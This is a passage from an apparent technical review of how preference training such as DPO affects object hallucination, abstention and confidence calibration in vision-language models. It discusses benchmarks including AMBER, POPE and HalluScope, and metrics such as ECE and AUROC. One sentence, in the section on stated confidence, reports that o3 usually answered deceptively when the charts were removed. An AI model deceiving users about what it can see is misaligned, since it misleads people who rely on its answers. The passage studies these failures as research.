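| POPE adversarial, F1 | 84.18 | 83.87–83.91 |

The descriptions improved considerably, but the yes-or-no answers did not. If the test used POPE's standard 3,000 questions, the percentages for standard DPO imply that the model said yes to 12 fewer absent objects and said no to 16 more present ones. It had become slightly less likely to say yes, but no better overall at identifying which objects were present.

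Coverage and CHAIR-i allow a similar estimate for the descriptions. For every 100 objects in the pictures, standard DPO removed about 1.6 invented mentions but also about 1.8 correct ones. The removal was still selective, since nearly half of the removed mentions were wrong, compared with about 8% of the original mentions.

Liu and colleagues combine the two AMBER scores into a single F1, the harmonic mean of coverage and the share of mentions that are correct. In the dining-table example, this F1 falls from 77.8 to 57.1 even though the invented fork is no longer in the description. For the model in *Beyond Seeing*, it falls from 66.3 to between 65.1 and 65.7. The latter drops are small, and Alqahtani and colleagues tested one base model without repeating the training runs. Someone who considers an invented object worse than a missing one might still prefer the trained model.

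The length of the preferred responses seems to have a large effect on training. Khayatan and colleagues generated some of their pairs by giving Qwen2-VL-7B a hint about which objects were present or absent. When only one of the two responses had a hint, the preferred descriptions averaged 95 tokens and the rejected ones 185. Training on these descriptions alone shortened the model's captions by more than 70%. When both responses had contrasting hints, the averages were nearly equal, at 106 and 103 tokens, and the captions stayed closer to their original length.

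Reducing hallucinations doesn't have to lower coverage. Liu and colleagues reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR-i on AMBER from 7.1% to 4.0% while coverage rose from 50.0% to 51.1%. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger improvement for LLaVA-1.5, with CHAIR-i falling from 8.8% to 2.3% and coverage rising from 50.1% to 59.3%. Caution can't explain that result, because the model described more of each picture while inventing less.

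### Absent objects and false assumptions

HalluScope is the benchmark in which Khayatan and colleagues asked about present objects, unrelated absent ones and plausible absent ones. To find a plausible one for each picture, they looked for an absent object that would fit the scene. They scored candidates by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two objects appear together with how often they would by chance:

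PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

If bats appear in 4% of pictures, caps in 5% and both in 2%, they appear together ten times as often as they would by chance, and the PMI is log 10, or 2.3. A candidate's score is the sum of its positive PMIs with everything in the picture. For one baseball scene, the highest-scoring absent object was a baseball cap. The benchmark includes a question about whether the picture contains a cap, followed by one about what logo is on the batter's cap, which assumes that there is a cap.

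LLaVA-1.5-7B rarely questioned such an assumption. To change this, Khayatan and colleagues developed HalluVL-DPO, which trains the model on generated images with several kinds of question. About two thirds of the questions that assume an object is present are about objects that are in the image, so the model can't succeed by rejecting every assumption. The table shows accuracy before and after training. Its last two rows come from CP-Bench, a separate benchmark of questions with true and false assumptions.

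| Questions answered correctly (%) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Present objects | 94.9 → 87.4 | 93.3 → 93.4 |
| Absent, unrelated objects | 89.2 → 94.0 | 96.6 → 96.1 |
| Absent, plausible objects | 58.5 → 76.5 | 85.3 → 83.3 |
| False assumptions | 5.9 → 83.5 | 58.0 → 80.4 |
| CP-Bench, false assumptions | 0.5 → 71.2 | 19.2 → 63.4 |
| CP-Bench, true assumptions | 100.0 → 75.5 | 88.0 → 75.3 |

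Both models became much better at rejecting false assumptions but also began to reject about a quarter of the true ones. LLaVA also missed more objects that were present. The proportion of denials in the training data probably contributed to this. In another experiment, Khayatan and colleagues trained LLaVA on 9,000 pairs of responses in which one response mentions an object and the other doesn't. Many of the preferred responses were denials. Accuracy reached 89.0% on plausible objects that were absent but fell to 74.7% on objects that were present.

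Reducing one kind of error doesn't guarantee reducing another, even a closely related one. Qwen learned to reject false assumptions without getting better at recognising that plausible objects were absent. When Khayatan and colleagues reimplemented an earlier method, Antidote, it raised LLaVA's score on false assumptions from 5.9% to 81.8% but lowered its accuracy on plausible absent objects from 58.5% to 53.9%. They also left out one type of training question at a time, which lowered performance mostly on benchmarks with similar questions, although pairs that differed in an object's attributes helped more broadly.

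The scoring also doesn't distinguish denials from abstentions. On CP-Bench, the judge counts "I can't tell" as rejecting the assumption, just like "there is no cap". HalluScope's judge is told to treat any uncertainty the same way. More frequent abstention could therefore explain some of the improvement on false assumptions and some of the errors on true ones. Reporting denials and abstentions separately would show whether this training affects abstention.

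### Why the model's own wording matters

The source of the preferred response affects how much a model can learn from it through DPO. Yang and colleagues call a response on-policy if the model already has a reasonable chance of producing it, and off-policy if that chance is close to zero. A correction written by GPT-4V is often off-policy for LLaVA, even when only a few words are wrong.

DPO is derived from an objective that rewards preferred responses but penalises moving too far from the reference model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities have changed. Yang and colleagues argue that a model can never learn a response whose original probability is close to zero because the divergence would become infinite, but this is true only in the limit as that probability approaches zero. For example, raising a response from one in a million to 50% gives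 a divergence of about 6.2, which is a penalty of 0.62 when β = 0.1.

In practice, the gradient is probably the bigger obstacle. As the refusal experiments suggested, the DPO loss can fall a long way while the preferred response remains very unlikely, and the pair then has little further influence on training. Microsoft Research's *OPA-DPO*, a blog post about the work of Yang and colleagues, compares such corrections to outliers that the model ignores.

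Their solution, on-policy alignment, adds a step before DPO:

1. The model answers questions about a set of images.
2. GPT-4V finds the hallucinations and corrects them with as few changes as possible.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on the corrected and reference responses makes them more likely.
4. DPO starts from this new model and prefers those responses to the originals.

With 4,800 examples, the two training steps together worked much better than either alone on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

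| Training | AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination (%) | AMBER, coverage (%) | Object HalBench, CHAIR-s (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 51.6 | 55.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 52.8 | 28.0 |
| DPO only | 22.6 | 48.0 | 23.0 |
| Both | 11.6 | 47.9 | 13.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO each removed about the same number of hallucinations, but only DPO reduced coverage. Yang and colleagues say that the final models tend towards "avoiding uncertain assertions", and the POPE results are consistent with this. On the adversarial set, precision rose from 89.1% to 95.6% while accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%. These figures imply that the model said yes to about 100 fewer absent objects but missed about 170 more present ones. On the combined AMBER score used by Liu and colleagues, this model gets 61.8, below the untrained model's 65.0.

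Supervised fine-tuning can also make hallucinations more common. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on up to 10,000 image descriptions written by Qwen3-VL-8B, a much stronger model. LLaVA's POPE score fell below its original 85.87 and kept falling as they added descriptions. Its own descriptions on AMBER also got worse. They suggest that Qwen's descriptions mentioned details LLaVA couldn't see, such as a small object in a corner, so LLaVA learned to add plausible details. Minimal corrections to a model's own responses give it fewer details it can't see to imitate.

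This mechanism could also produce uncertainty hallucinations. If a stronger model recognises a street from the shape of its lamp posts, it might correctly include "Lyon" in its description. A weaker model that can't distinguish those lamp posts can learn only that descriptions of streets tend to include a city name. Chen and colleagues measured only invented objects, so whether this happens is unknown.

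On-policy training doesn't help every model. Kong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Matters*, applied the method of Yang and colleagues to four models that reason before they answer. CHAIR-s fell by about five points in two, hardly changed in a third, and rose from 36.7% to 40.0% in the fourth. Most of the remaining hallucinations were in the reasoning rather than the final answer. When the reasoning contained no invented object, neither did the answer. Kong and colleagues got better results, with CHAIR-s down to between 18.7% and 24.3%, by also training the models to prefer an answer more strongly after sound reasoning than after corrupted reasoning.

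Gains on LLaVA-1.5 may not carry over to newer models. Zou and colleagues found that standard DPO barely reduced the share of Qwen2.5-VL's AMBER descriptions that contained a hallucination, from 21.1% to 20.5%. Another group reduced it from 44.4% to 22.6% with the 3-billion-parameter version of the same model, so model size and training data probably matter too.

### Weighting words by the model's uncertainty

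The drop to 22.6% came from standard DPO, the baseline for a new method that also uses the model's uncertainty and lowered the figure to 14.7%. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* that DPO scores a response as a whole, even though only some of its words depend on the image. They change how strongly training acts on individual tokens.

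The method first adds noise to the image and finds the token that the model now considers most likely. This is roughly what the model would guess without seeing clearly. It then returns to the clear image and compares the scores of the two tokens:

u = z(g | clear image) − z(a | clear image)

- a is the token that actually comes next in the training response.
- g is the model's top choice with the noisy image.
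- z is the score the model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities.

A high u means that the model scores its guess above the token in the response even when given the clear image. Suppose a preferred response mentions ships on the horizon, and the model's guess with the noisy image is "buildings". If the model scores "buildings" at 6.0 and "ships" at 4.5 with the clear image, then u is 1.5.

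The method also measures each token's visual sensitivity, which is how much its score drops when the image becomes noisy. If "ships" scores 4.4 with the noisy image, its sensitivity is only 0.1, so the model is barely using the image to predict it. Training then changes the weight of two groups of tokens:

- **Preferred response:** for the 40% of tokens with the lowest sensitivity, the weight is 1 + α σ((u − m)/s).
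- **Rejected response:** for the 40% of tokens with the highest sensitivity, the weight is 1 − α σ((u − m)/s).

Here m is a low quantile of u among the selected tokens, s is their standard deviation, and σ is the sigmoid function. All other tokens keep a weight of 1. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, α is 0.3. If m is 0.5 and s is 1, "ships" gets a weight of 1.22, so training pushes its probability up 22% harder than usual. A token with the same u in the second group gets a weight of 0.78. The lower weight protects correct details in rejected responses, since a response with one invented object may describe everything else accurately.

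The benefit over standard DPO depends on the training data. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which starts at 34.7% on AMBER.

| Training data | AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination: standard DPO (%) | With token weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V, 5,700 pairs | 22.9 | 17.4 |
| RLAIF-V, 16,000 pairs | 13.4 | 12.5 |

Changing the data therefore made a bigger difference than changing the weights. On the RLHF-V data, weighting only the preferred responses gave 17.1%, so this accounts for nearly all of the method's gain. Zhang and colleagues don't report AMBER's coverage score, so it's hard to tell how much the trained models leave out. They acknowledge that the models answer yes less often. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions fell from 90.0% to 85.1%.

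This method measures the model's uncertainty, not whether the question can be answered. Zhang and colleagues tested it on Object HalBench, MMHal-Bench and AMBER, and report no results for unanswerable questions. The formula suggests that the method wouldn't detect an uncertainty hallucination. If the model answers "Paris" for both the clear and the noisy image of the white wall, g and a are the same token, so u is zero.

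The method could even make the error more common. Suppose an annotator knew where the photograph was taken, so the preferred response includes "Lyon". Nothing on the wall favors Lyon over Paris, so u is high and sensitivity is low, just as with the ships. Training would then push "Lyon" up harder than standard DPO does. The formula treats everything in the preferred response as visible in the picture, so it can't distinguish a detail the model has overlooked from one the image doesn't contain.

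One of the paper's examples comes close to this problem. The preferred response mentions other people in the background, who are present but may be too small for the model to detect. The method puts extra weight on those words. Zhang and colleagues consider this useful but admit that the model's vision may limit what it can learn. The results of Chen and colleagues suggest that a model trained to report what it can't detect may learn to guess.

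### Which gains could reach open questions

The tendency to leave out doubtful details is the improvement most likely to carry over. A model that mentions fewer uncertain objects in a description might also be less likely to name a city unprompted. This is plausible because the training seems to be selective, at least in *Beyond Seeing*, where the omitted mentions were wrong far more often than the rest. Checking this would require counting unsupported place names, dates and relationships in descriptions, which CHAIR doesn't do.

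When a user asks directly which city a street is in, the model can't respond by leaving the city out. It has to name one or say that the picture doesn't show which city it is, and preference pairs about invented objects seldom include the second kind of response. Learning to say "there is no cap" doesn't help much either, because the street is in some city and the question contains no false assumption to reject.

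Zou and colleagues' method comes closer to training the right behaviour. It uses three versions of each image: one that enlarges the region relevant to the question, the original, and a degraded one. The loss favours the correct answer more strongly when the evidence is clearer. If a street sign reads "Lyon", the model should learn to be less sure of that answer when the sign is illegible. But the loss doesn't specify which answer should become more likely instead. It could be "I can't read the sign" or "Porto".

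The most direct evidence so far is discouraging. When Chandu and colleagues trained Qwen-VL-Chat with DPO on ordinary preference data, it got no better at recognising questions about missing information. However, those data concerned helpfulness and faithfulness in general, not invented objects specifically. Khayatan and colleagues also tested their models on HallusionBench, which includes questions with ambiguous or incomplete cues but requires yes or no answers. Their unweighted method barely changed LLaVA's score, from 81.4 to 82.0 out of 300.

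Alqahtani et al., Khayatan et al., Yang et al. and Zhang et al. don't report how often their trained models decline questions that an image can't settle. This would be fairly easy to test for HA-DPO, HALVA, RLAIF-V and on-policy alignment, because weights of models trained with these methods are public, and Liu et al. have already downloaded them for other tests. Running these models and the original LLaVA-1.5 on matched answerable and unanswerable questions would show whether training against invented objects changes how a model responds to missing evidence.

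## How alignment training changes confidence

A model can make fewer errors after training and still be more confident in the errors that remain. On open questions, low confidence in an answer such as "Lyon" can alert the user or cause software to withhold it. If training removes that signal, the remaining uncertainty hallucinations become harder to catch. The evidence that this happens is fairly good for text-only models. It is weaker for questions about images, and some of the published figures are inconsistent.

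### Measuring confidence

Researchers measure confidence in several ways, which can disagree about the same answer.

- Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the token it produces. For an answer of several tokens, researchers often take the geometric mean, so that long answers don't automatically score lower than short ones.
- Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over all possible next tokens. The formula is −Σ p log p. An even split between "Lyon" and "Porto" gives 0.69, while 98% on "Paris" and 1% on each of the other two gives 0.11.
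- Semantic entropy applies the same formula to the meanings of several sampled answers.
- Stated confidence is a number the model writes in its reply, such as "90%". The model generates this number like any other text, so it need not match the token probabilities.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

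ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. In the invented example below, a model answers 100 questions before and after training.

| | Answers at 95% confidence | Answers at 50% confidence | All errors | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80, of which 60 right | 20, of which 10 right | 30 | 0.16 |
| After | 100, of which 75 right | none | 25 | 0.20 |

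Before training, the first bin has a gap of 20 points and contains 80% of the answers, so ECE is 0.8 × 0.20, or 0.16. After training, the model makes five fewer errors, but the number of errors at 95% confidence rises from 20 to 25.

A low ECE doesn't show that a model has used the image. If 60% of the white walls in a test are in Paris, a model that always answers "Paris" with 60% confidence has an ECE of zero. Its AUROC, which here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, would be 0.5, the same as chance.

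### Uncertain words and invented details

Researchers had linked uncertainty to hallucination before today's vision-language models existed. In *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, Xiao and Wang (2021) trained four image-captioning models and computed the entropy of the model's prediction each time it generated a word for an object or an action. They then checked about 400 verbs per model by hand. In the simplest model, no verb with an entropy below 1.6 misdescribed the picture, but 31% of those with an entropy above 4 did. In the most accurate model, a transformer, the error rate was 3% for the group of verbs with the lowest entropy and 44% for the group with the highest.

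Xiao and Wang also separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty by comparing the predictions of several models. The average entropy of the individual predictions gives the aleatoric part. Subtracting this average from the entropy of the combined prediction gives the epistemic part, which is large when the models disagree.

Suppose three models choose among three words. If each model gives every word a probability of one third, the combined entropy is 1.10 and all of it is aleatoric. If each model puts 98% on a different word, the combined entropy is still 1.10, but 0.99 of it is epistemic.

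Epistemic uncertainty correlated slightly more strongly with object hallucination (0.27 to 0.36 across the four models) than aleatoric uncertainty did (0.13 to 0.30). Both correlations are weak, since even 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation. One high-entropy example was the word "cake" for a group of candles that looked like a cake, which is a similarity hallucination. Entropy therefore seems to reflect difficulty identifying what is in the picture, which differs from recognising that the picture doesn't contain enough information to answer a question.

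*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) describes the same pattern in newer models. It measures the uncertainty of each object as the negative logarithm of its token probability, and most invented objects have high uncertainty.

Seo, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *On Epistemic Uncertainty of Visual Tokens for Object Hallucinations*, looked for the problem in the vision encoder, an earlier part of the system. They first used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the encoder many times with randomly chosen parts switched off. If the vector for one patch of the image changes a lot between runs, the encoder is uncertain about that patch. They grouped patches by this variance and found that higher-variance groups were associated with more invented objects in captions.

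The rank correlations had p-values below 0.05, which Seo and colleagues take as a sign of a strong relationship. But a p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no relationship, not how strong the relationship is. The correlations are also between group averages, which remove much of the variation between images, so a relationship that is clear across groups could still be a poor guide to any single caption.

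Monte Carlo dropout needed 1,000 runs per image, so Seo and colleagues developed a substitute that is about five times faster. Over 100 steps, it searches for tiny pixel changes that disturb the encoder's output as much as possible, then marks the patches whose vectors move most in the early layers. The encoder ignores those patches in its middle layers. This method required no training and reduced both uncertainty and invented objects, again with p-values below 0.05. *Enhancing Vision-Language Model Reliability with Uncertainty-Guided Dropout Decoding* applies a similar idea during text generation, after translating each patch into the language model's vocabulary.

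Neither method is likely to help with the white wall, since the encoder could be certain of every patch while the city remains unknown.

### Confident errors in text-only models

Software can flag invented details if they usually come with high uncertainty. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether that still works after alignment training. They compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 text-only trivia questions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and counted an error as highly confident if this was at least 95%.

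In the table, the first number in each pair is for the base model and the second is for the aligned one. The fourth column is calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Errors at 95% confidence or above | Share of such answers that are wrong (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3 → 41.6 | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9 → 24.8 | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9 → 37.9 | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6 → 25.6 | 0.042 → 0.400 |
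| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.3 → 45.6 | 38 → 596 | 2.6 → 10.7 | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7 → 47.6 | 56 → 560 | 3.2 → 10.5 | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0 → 43.4 | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7 → 23.5 | 0.066 → 0.371 |

The share of highly confident answers that were wrong rose 3- to 10-fold with alignment training. The number of highly confident errors rose 10- to 35-fold, but this overstates the loss of reliability because the aligned models also gave far more correct answers with high confidence. A user who trusted only answers with at least 95% confidence would have been wrong less than 4% of the time with any of the base models, consistent with their stated confidence, but up to a quarter of the time with the aligned ones.

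The aligned models were also 8 to 11 points less accurate in this comparison, so some of the increase in ECE comes from answering fewer questions correctly. But the paper's breakdown by dataset must describe a different test, because accuracy rises after alignment there. Mistral-7B improves from 28.5% to 38.2% on one set of questions and from 45.1% to 59.6% on the other.

Confident errors increase whichever set is right, but the size of the increase depends on the set. In the second set, Qwen3-8B's confident errors rise about 10-fold instead of 35-fold, and only 8% of the aligned model's highly confident answers are wrong.

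After alignment training, sampling more answers no longer exposed the errors. When Huang and colleagues drew ten new answers to each question that an aligned model had got wrong with high confidence, the model repeated the same wrong answer in 68.4% of cases. Semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, so it cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in the base models but only 0.51 in the aligned ones, which is close to chance.

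The models retained some information about their errors. Among answers at or above 95% confidence, the entropy of the final output separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.69 for Mistral-7B and 0.73 for Qwen3-8B. Probes on Mistral-7B's late activations did better, at 0.81 in the base version and 0.80 after ten passes of DPO. These probes predict whether a factual answer is right, not whether evidence is missing, but the result fits the idea that alignment training changes a model's output more than its internal representations.

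Huang and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to reply "I do not know" unless it was completely confident. This removed 75% of its highly confident errors but also 35% of its highly confident correct answers. No method they tried removed more than 8.3% of the errors while keeping at least 97% of the correct answers.

### Chat formatting and training stages

Instruction-tuned models normally receive questions in a chat format, which could itself raise their confidence. To test this, Huang and colleagues also gave the aligned models plain text prompts. The last column is calculated from their counts of highly confident errors.

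| Model | Base | Aligned, chat format | Aligned, plain prompt | Share of the increase that remains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34 |

They conclude that changes to the model's weights account for most of the overconfidence. This is inconsistent with their results for LLaMA and Qwen, where most of the increase disappeared when the chat format was removed. Training still had an effect, since even with plain prompts the aligned models made 4 to 14 times as many highly confident errors as the base models.

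The control is also imperfect because the base models' prompt included an instruction and two worked examples, while the plain prompt for the aligned models contained only the question. Some of the remaining difference could come from the missing examples.

Comparing checkpoints from one training process gives better evidence about each method. The open project Tülu 3 published its version of LLaMA-3.1-8B after every stage. The final stage is reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify. All four checkpoints gave answers of about three tokens, so differences in length hardly affect the comparison.

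| Stage | Highly confident errors | Share of highly confident answers that are wrong (%) | Entropy of the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4.2 | 3.63 |
| After SFT | 258 | 8.0 | 2.82 |
| After DPO | 621 | 11.6 | 2.15 |
| After reinforcement learning | 852 | 13.5 | 1.94 |

Every stage made the model more confident and its high confidence less trustworthy. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO had similar effects on the share of wrong answers, and reinforcement learning had a smaller effect. Each stage used different training data, so the table can't show how much of a change comes from the method.

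Results from a second series, based on Mistral-7B, are harder to interpret. Highly confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. The SFT model answered in sentences of about ten tokens, and ordinary words such as "the" or "official" lowered its average probability. With a threshold of 80% instead of 95%, it made 1,473 confident errors, slightly more than the base model's 1,341.

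Huang and colleagues measure uncertainty by the entropy of the first token, which the length of the reply doesn't affect. This works if the reply begins with the answer, but if it begins "The director of the film was", the first token's entropy reflects little of the model's uncertainty about the name.

### A limit on the DPO margin

Huang and colleagues trace part of the overconfidence to the DPO loss, which keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses grows. If Δ is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one, the slope of the loss with respect to Δ is −βσ(−βΔ), which never reaches zero. Training can therefore still widen the gap when the model has not learned that either response is true.

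This explanation is limited. The push weakens quickly, falling to about 4% of its starting strength by the time βΔ reaches 3.8. The argument also applies only to the pairs in the training data, and it doesn't prove that a wider gap on those pairs raises the model's confidence in wrong answers to other questions, which is what the trivia test measured.

Their remedy stops rewarding a pair once the gap is large enough:

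loss = −log σ(min(βΔ, M)), where M = M₀ exp(−γH / log V)

- M is the largest gap that training rewards.
- H is the entropy of the reference model's first token.
- V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.
- M₀ and γ are constants, set to 3.8 and 1.

The limit, M, is lower when the reference model was unsure. With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, M is 3.8 if the reference model's entropy is zero and 2.85 if it is 3. Once βΔ exceeds M, the pair no longer affects training.

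They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, which made 1,615 highly confident errors beforehand, on 3,000 preference pairs.

| Passes over the data | Highly confident errors, DPO | With the limit | Accuracy, DPO (%) | With the limit (%) | ECE, DPO | With the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6 | 47.6 | 0.282 | 0.279 |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8 | 47.6 | 0.391 | 0.332 |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9 | 47.6 | 0.410 | 0.363 |

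The largest reduction, 35.3%, came after eight passes in a stress test that deliberately overtrained the model. The reduction after one pass was 2.4%. After eight passes, the limited version made only 3.5% fewer highly confident errors than the model before any DPO. ECE also kept rising with the limit in place, so the method prevented much of the damage from repeated training but did not restore calibration.

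None of these experiments involved images. A vision-language model contains a language model that has usually gone through similar training, so it could well inherit the overconfidence. But an image can supply evidence that a trivia question lacks, and training on images might teach the model to take that evidence into account.

### Stated confidence about images

In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked vision-language models to answer questions and state their confidence as a percentage. The table gives results for exam questions (MMMU-Pro), visual mathematics (MathVision), and problems that appear once as an image and once as equivalent text (IsoBench).

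| Model | MMMU-Pro accuracy (%) | MMMU-Pro ECE | MathVision ECE | IsoBench ECE, image / text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7 | 0.047 | 0.111 | 0.037 / 0.081 |
| o4-mini | 68.7 | 0.174 | 0.327 | 0.110 / 0.058 |
| o1 | 70.4 | 0.245 | 0.447 | 0.265 / 0.109 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0 | 0.321 | 0.535 | 0.216 / 0.131 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.8 | 0.392 | 0.580 | 0.431 / 0.200 |
| InternVL3-78B | 55.1 | 0.387 | 0.617 | 0.412 / 0.198 |

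Most of the models were badly overconfident. GPT-4.1 got only 65% of the MMMU-Pro questions right, but its average confidence was about 97% if it was overconfident in every bin. OpenAI's o3 was right more often, and its average confidence was at most 79%.

Most models were also worse calibrated on images than on the same problems in text. On the mathematics part of IsoBench, Qwen2.5-VL-72B had an ECE of 0.353 with images and 0.008 with text. Xuan and colleagues note that the models often stated high confidence whether or not they could solve the visual version. When a model always states high confidence, lower accuracy raises its ECE, so part of this gap comes from images being harder.

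They attribute the good results of o3 and o4-mini to training that lets them use images in their reasoning. This is plausible but hard to test, since OpenAI has not published how it trained them. Two versions of Kimi-VL, one instruction-tuned and one trained to reason in text, allow a closer comparison. The reasoning version had a lower ECE on five of seven tests, mostly by small amounts, and a higher ECE on the other two.

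A model can be well calibrated on ordinary questions and still fail to notice missing evidence. The best-calibrated model in this survey, o3, usually answered deceptively when OpenAI removed the charts.

### Preference training before and after

To find out how preference training affects confidence about images, researchers need to test the same vision-language model before and after training. Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *SAVOR* while testing their own method. They trained InternVL3-8B with several existing methods on the same 100,000 prompts and asked each version to state its confidence. The table shows ECE and AUROC for POPE's adversarial questions.

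| Training | AMBER, invented objects (%) | POPE adversarial, F1 (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 82.1 | 0.175 | 0.645 |
| HA-DPO | 9.1 | 88.1 | 0.239 | 0.618 |
| RLHF-V | 8.8 | 88.7 | 0.258 | 0.605 |
| GRPO with a reward for correct answers | 8.3 | 89.2 | 0.272 | 0.588 |
| SAVOR | 6.2 | 91.1 | 0.085 | 0.864 |

HA-DPO and RLHF-V halved the rate of invented objects but made calibration worse. Three other preference methods, including HALVA and mDPO, had the same effect, with expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.216 and 0.236. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning hardly changed ECE, which was 0.183. The pattern was similar for Qwen3-VL-8B.

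The figures can't support Ding and colleagues' interpretation of this as growing overconfidence. Half of POPE's questions have the answer yes, so the RLHF-V model's F1 of 88.7% means that it got at most 12.7% of all the questions wrong. Overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the error rate, because even a model with 100% confidence in every answer would be overconfident by only that amount. Unless one of the published numbers is wrong, at least half of the model's ECE of 0.258 must therefore come from underconfidence.

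The fall in AUROC is better evidence, because AUROC doesn't depend on whether confidence is too high or too low overall. After preference training, the model's stated confidence was slightly worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The fall could partly reflect formatting, because Ding and colleagues counted replies with no stated confidence as 100% confident. A model that often left out its confidence would therefore get the same score on many right and wrong answers.

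This comparison shows that a model can invent fewer objects while its stated confidence becomes less useful. Unlike the text experiments, it doesn't establish that the model was surer of its remaining errors. POPE has no unanswerable questions, so the effect on open questions is unknown.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

SAVOR trains a model to state its confidence accurately. It begins with supervised fine-tuning on 50,000 examples whose replies give a confidence for the whole answer and for each visual detail. Ding and colleagues estimate the confidence for each detail by sampling five responses and counting how many support it.

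The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO. It rewards correct answers and gives each response a penalty of (c − a)², where c is the stated confidence and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average penalty is lowest when the stated confidence matches the model's actual chance of being right. If a model is right 60% of the time, its average penalty is 0.33 when it states 90% and 0.24 when it states 60%. The training also gives a bonus for lower ECE within each group of eight responses.

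When the finished model is less than 50% confident, it enlarges the part of the image it attended to most and answers again. If it is still below 50%, it replies "I am not sure." The model enlarged part of the image on 14.2% of prompts.

ECE fell to 0.085, and AUROC rose to 0.864. Without the two calibration terms in the reward, ECE was 0.268, while F1 on all of POPE fell only from 92.4% to 91.8%. The model trained without those terms had also learned to state its confidence during the first stage, so most of the improvement comes from the calibration reward rather than from practice with the format.

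The method still judges whether evidence is missing by how often the model is right. It rewards "I am not sure" only if fewer than 40% of the eight responses are correct, and penalises that answer on questions classed as answerable. If "Paris" is correct for 60% of images of white walls, the model would still learn to answer "Paris", as it could with an ordinary confidence threshold, but it would state 60% confidence, so the user would know the answer is uncertain.

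SAVOR would be more useful for a street that could be in any of a hundred cities. Each guess would have a low chance of being right, so calibrated confidence would be low enough to trigger an abstention. However, Ding and colleagues list questions that require knowledge from outside the image among the remaining failures, and identifying the city requires such knowledge.

Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to rewarding attention to evidence. Their method compares confidence values with each other and doesn't need a target for any single answer. It adds two penalties to GRPO:

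- Ranking: max(0, 0.05 − (c_right − c_wrong)). For two responses to the same question, the right one should have higher confidence by at least five points. If the right answer has 80% and the wrong one 90%, the penalty is 0.15.
- Corruption: max(0, c_corrupted − c_clean + m + αs). The same question should get lower confidence with a damaged image than with a clean one. Here s is the severity of the damage, and m and α set how large the drop should be.

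The evaluation covered three models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, using clean images and images with five levels of damage. The table compares results for ordinary GRPO and the full method, averaged over the levels.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 51.4 → 58.0 | 0.329 → 0.294 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.6 → 63.4 | 0.330 → 0.284 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 43.8 → 54.4 | 0.359 → 0.311 |

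Only the result for Qwen2.5-VL-7B clearly suggests that the model became less confident. If the models were overconfident in every bin, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. On that assumption, average confidence fell from about 96% to 92% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B but rose in the other two models, from 84% to 87% and from 80% to 86%. Those two became better calibrated because they got more questions right. The baseline had already been trained with GRPO, so the experiment can't show whether the full method leaves a model better calibrated than it was before reinforcement learning.

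By the same calculation, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average confidence after the full training barely changed with image quality, at about 91% with clean images and 92% with severely damaged ones. Accuracy fell only from 64.3% to 62.4%, so a large drop in confidence would not have been justified. The model could evidently answer most of these questions with little help from the image, which makes the benchmarks a poor test of whether confidence changes with the evidence.

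Like the method of Zou and colleagues, the corruption penalty could make a model less confident when a street sign becomes illegible. It would not apply to a clean photograph of a white wall, because training teaches the model to be more confident about the clean version of an image than the corrupted one.

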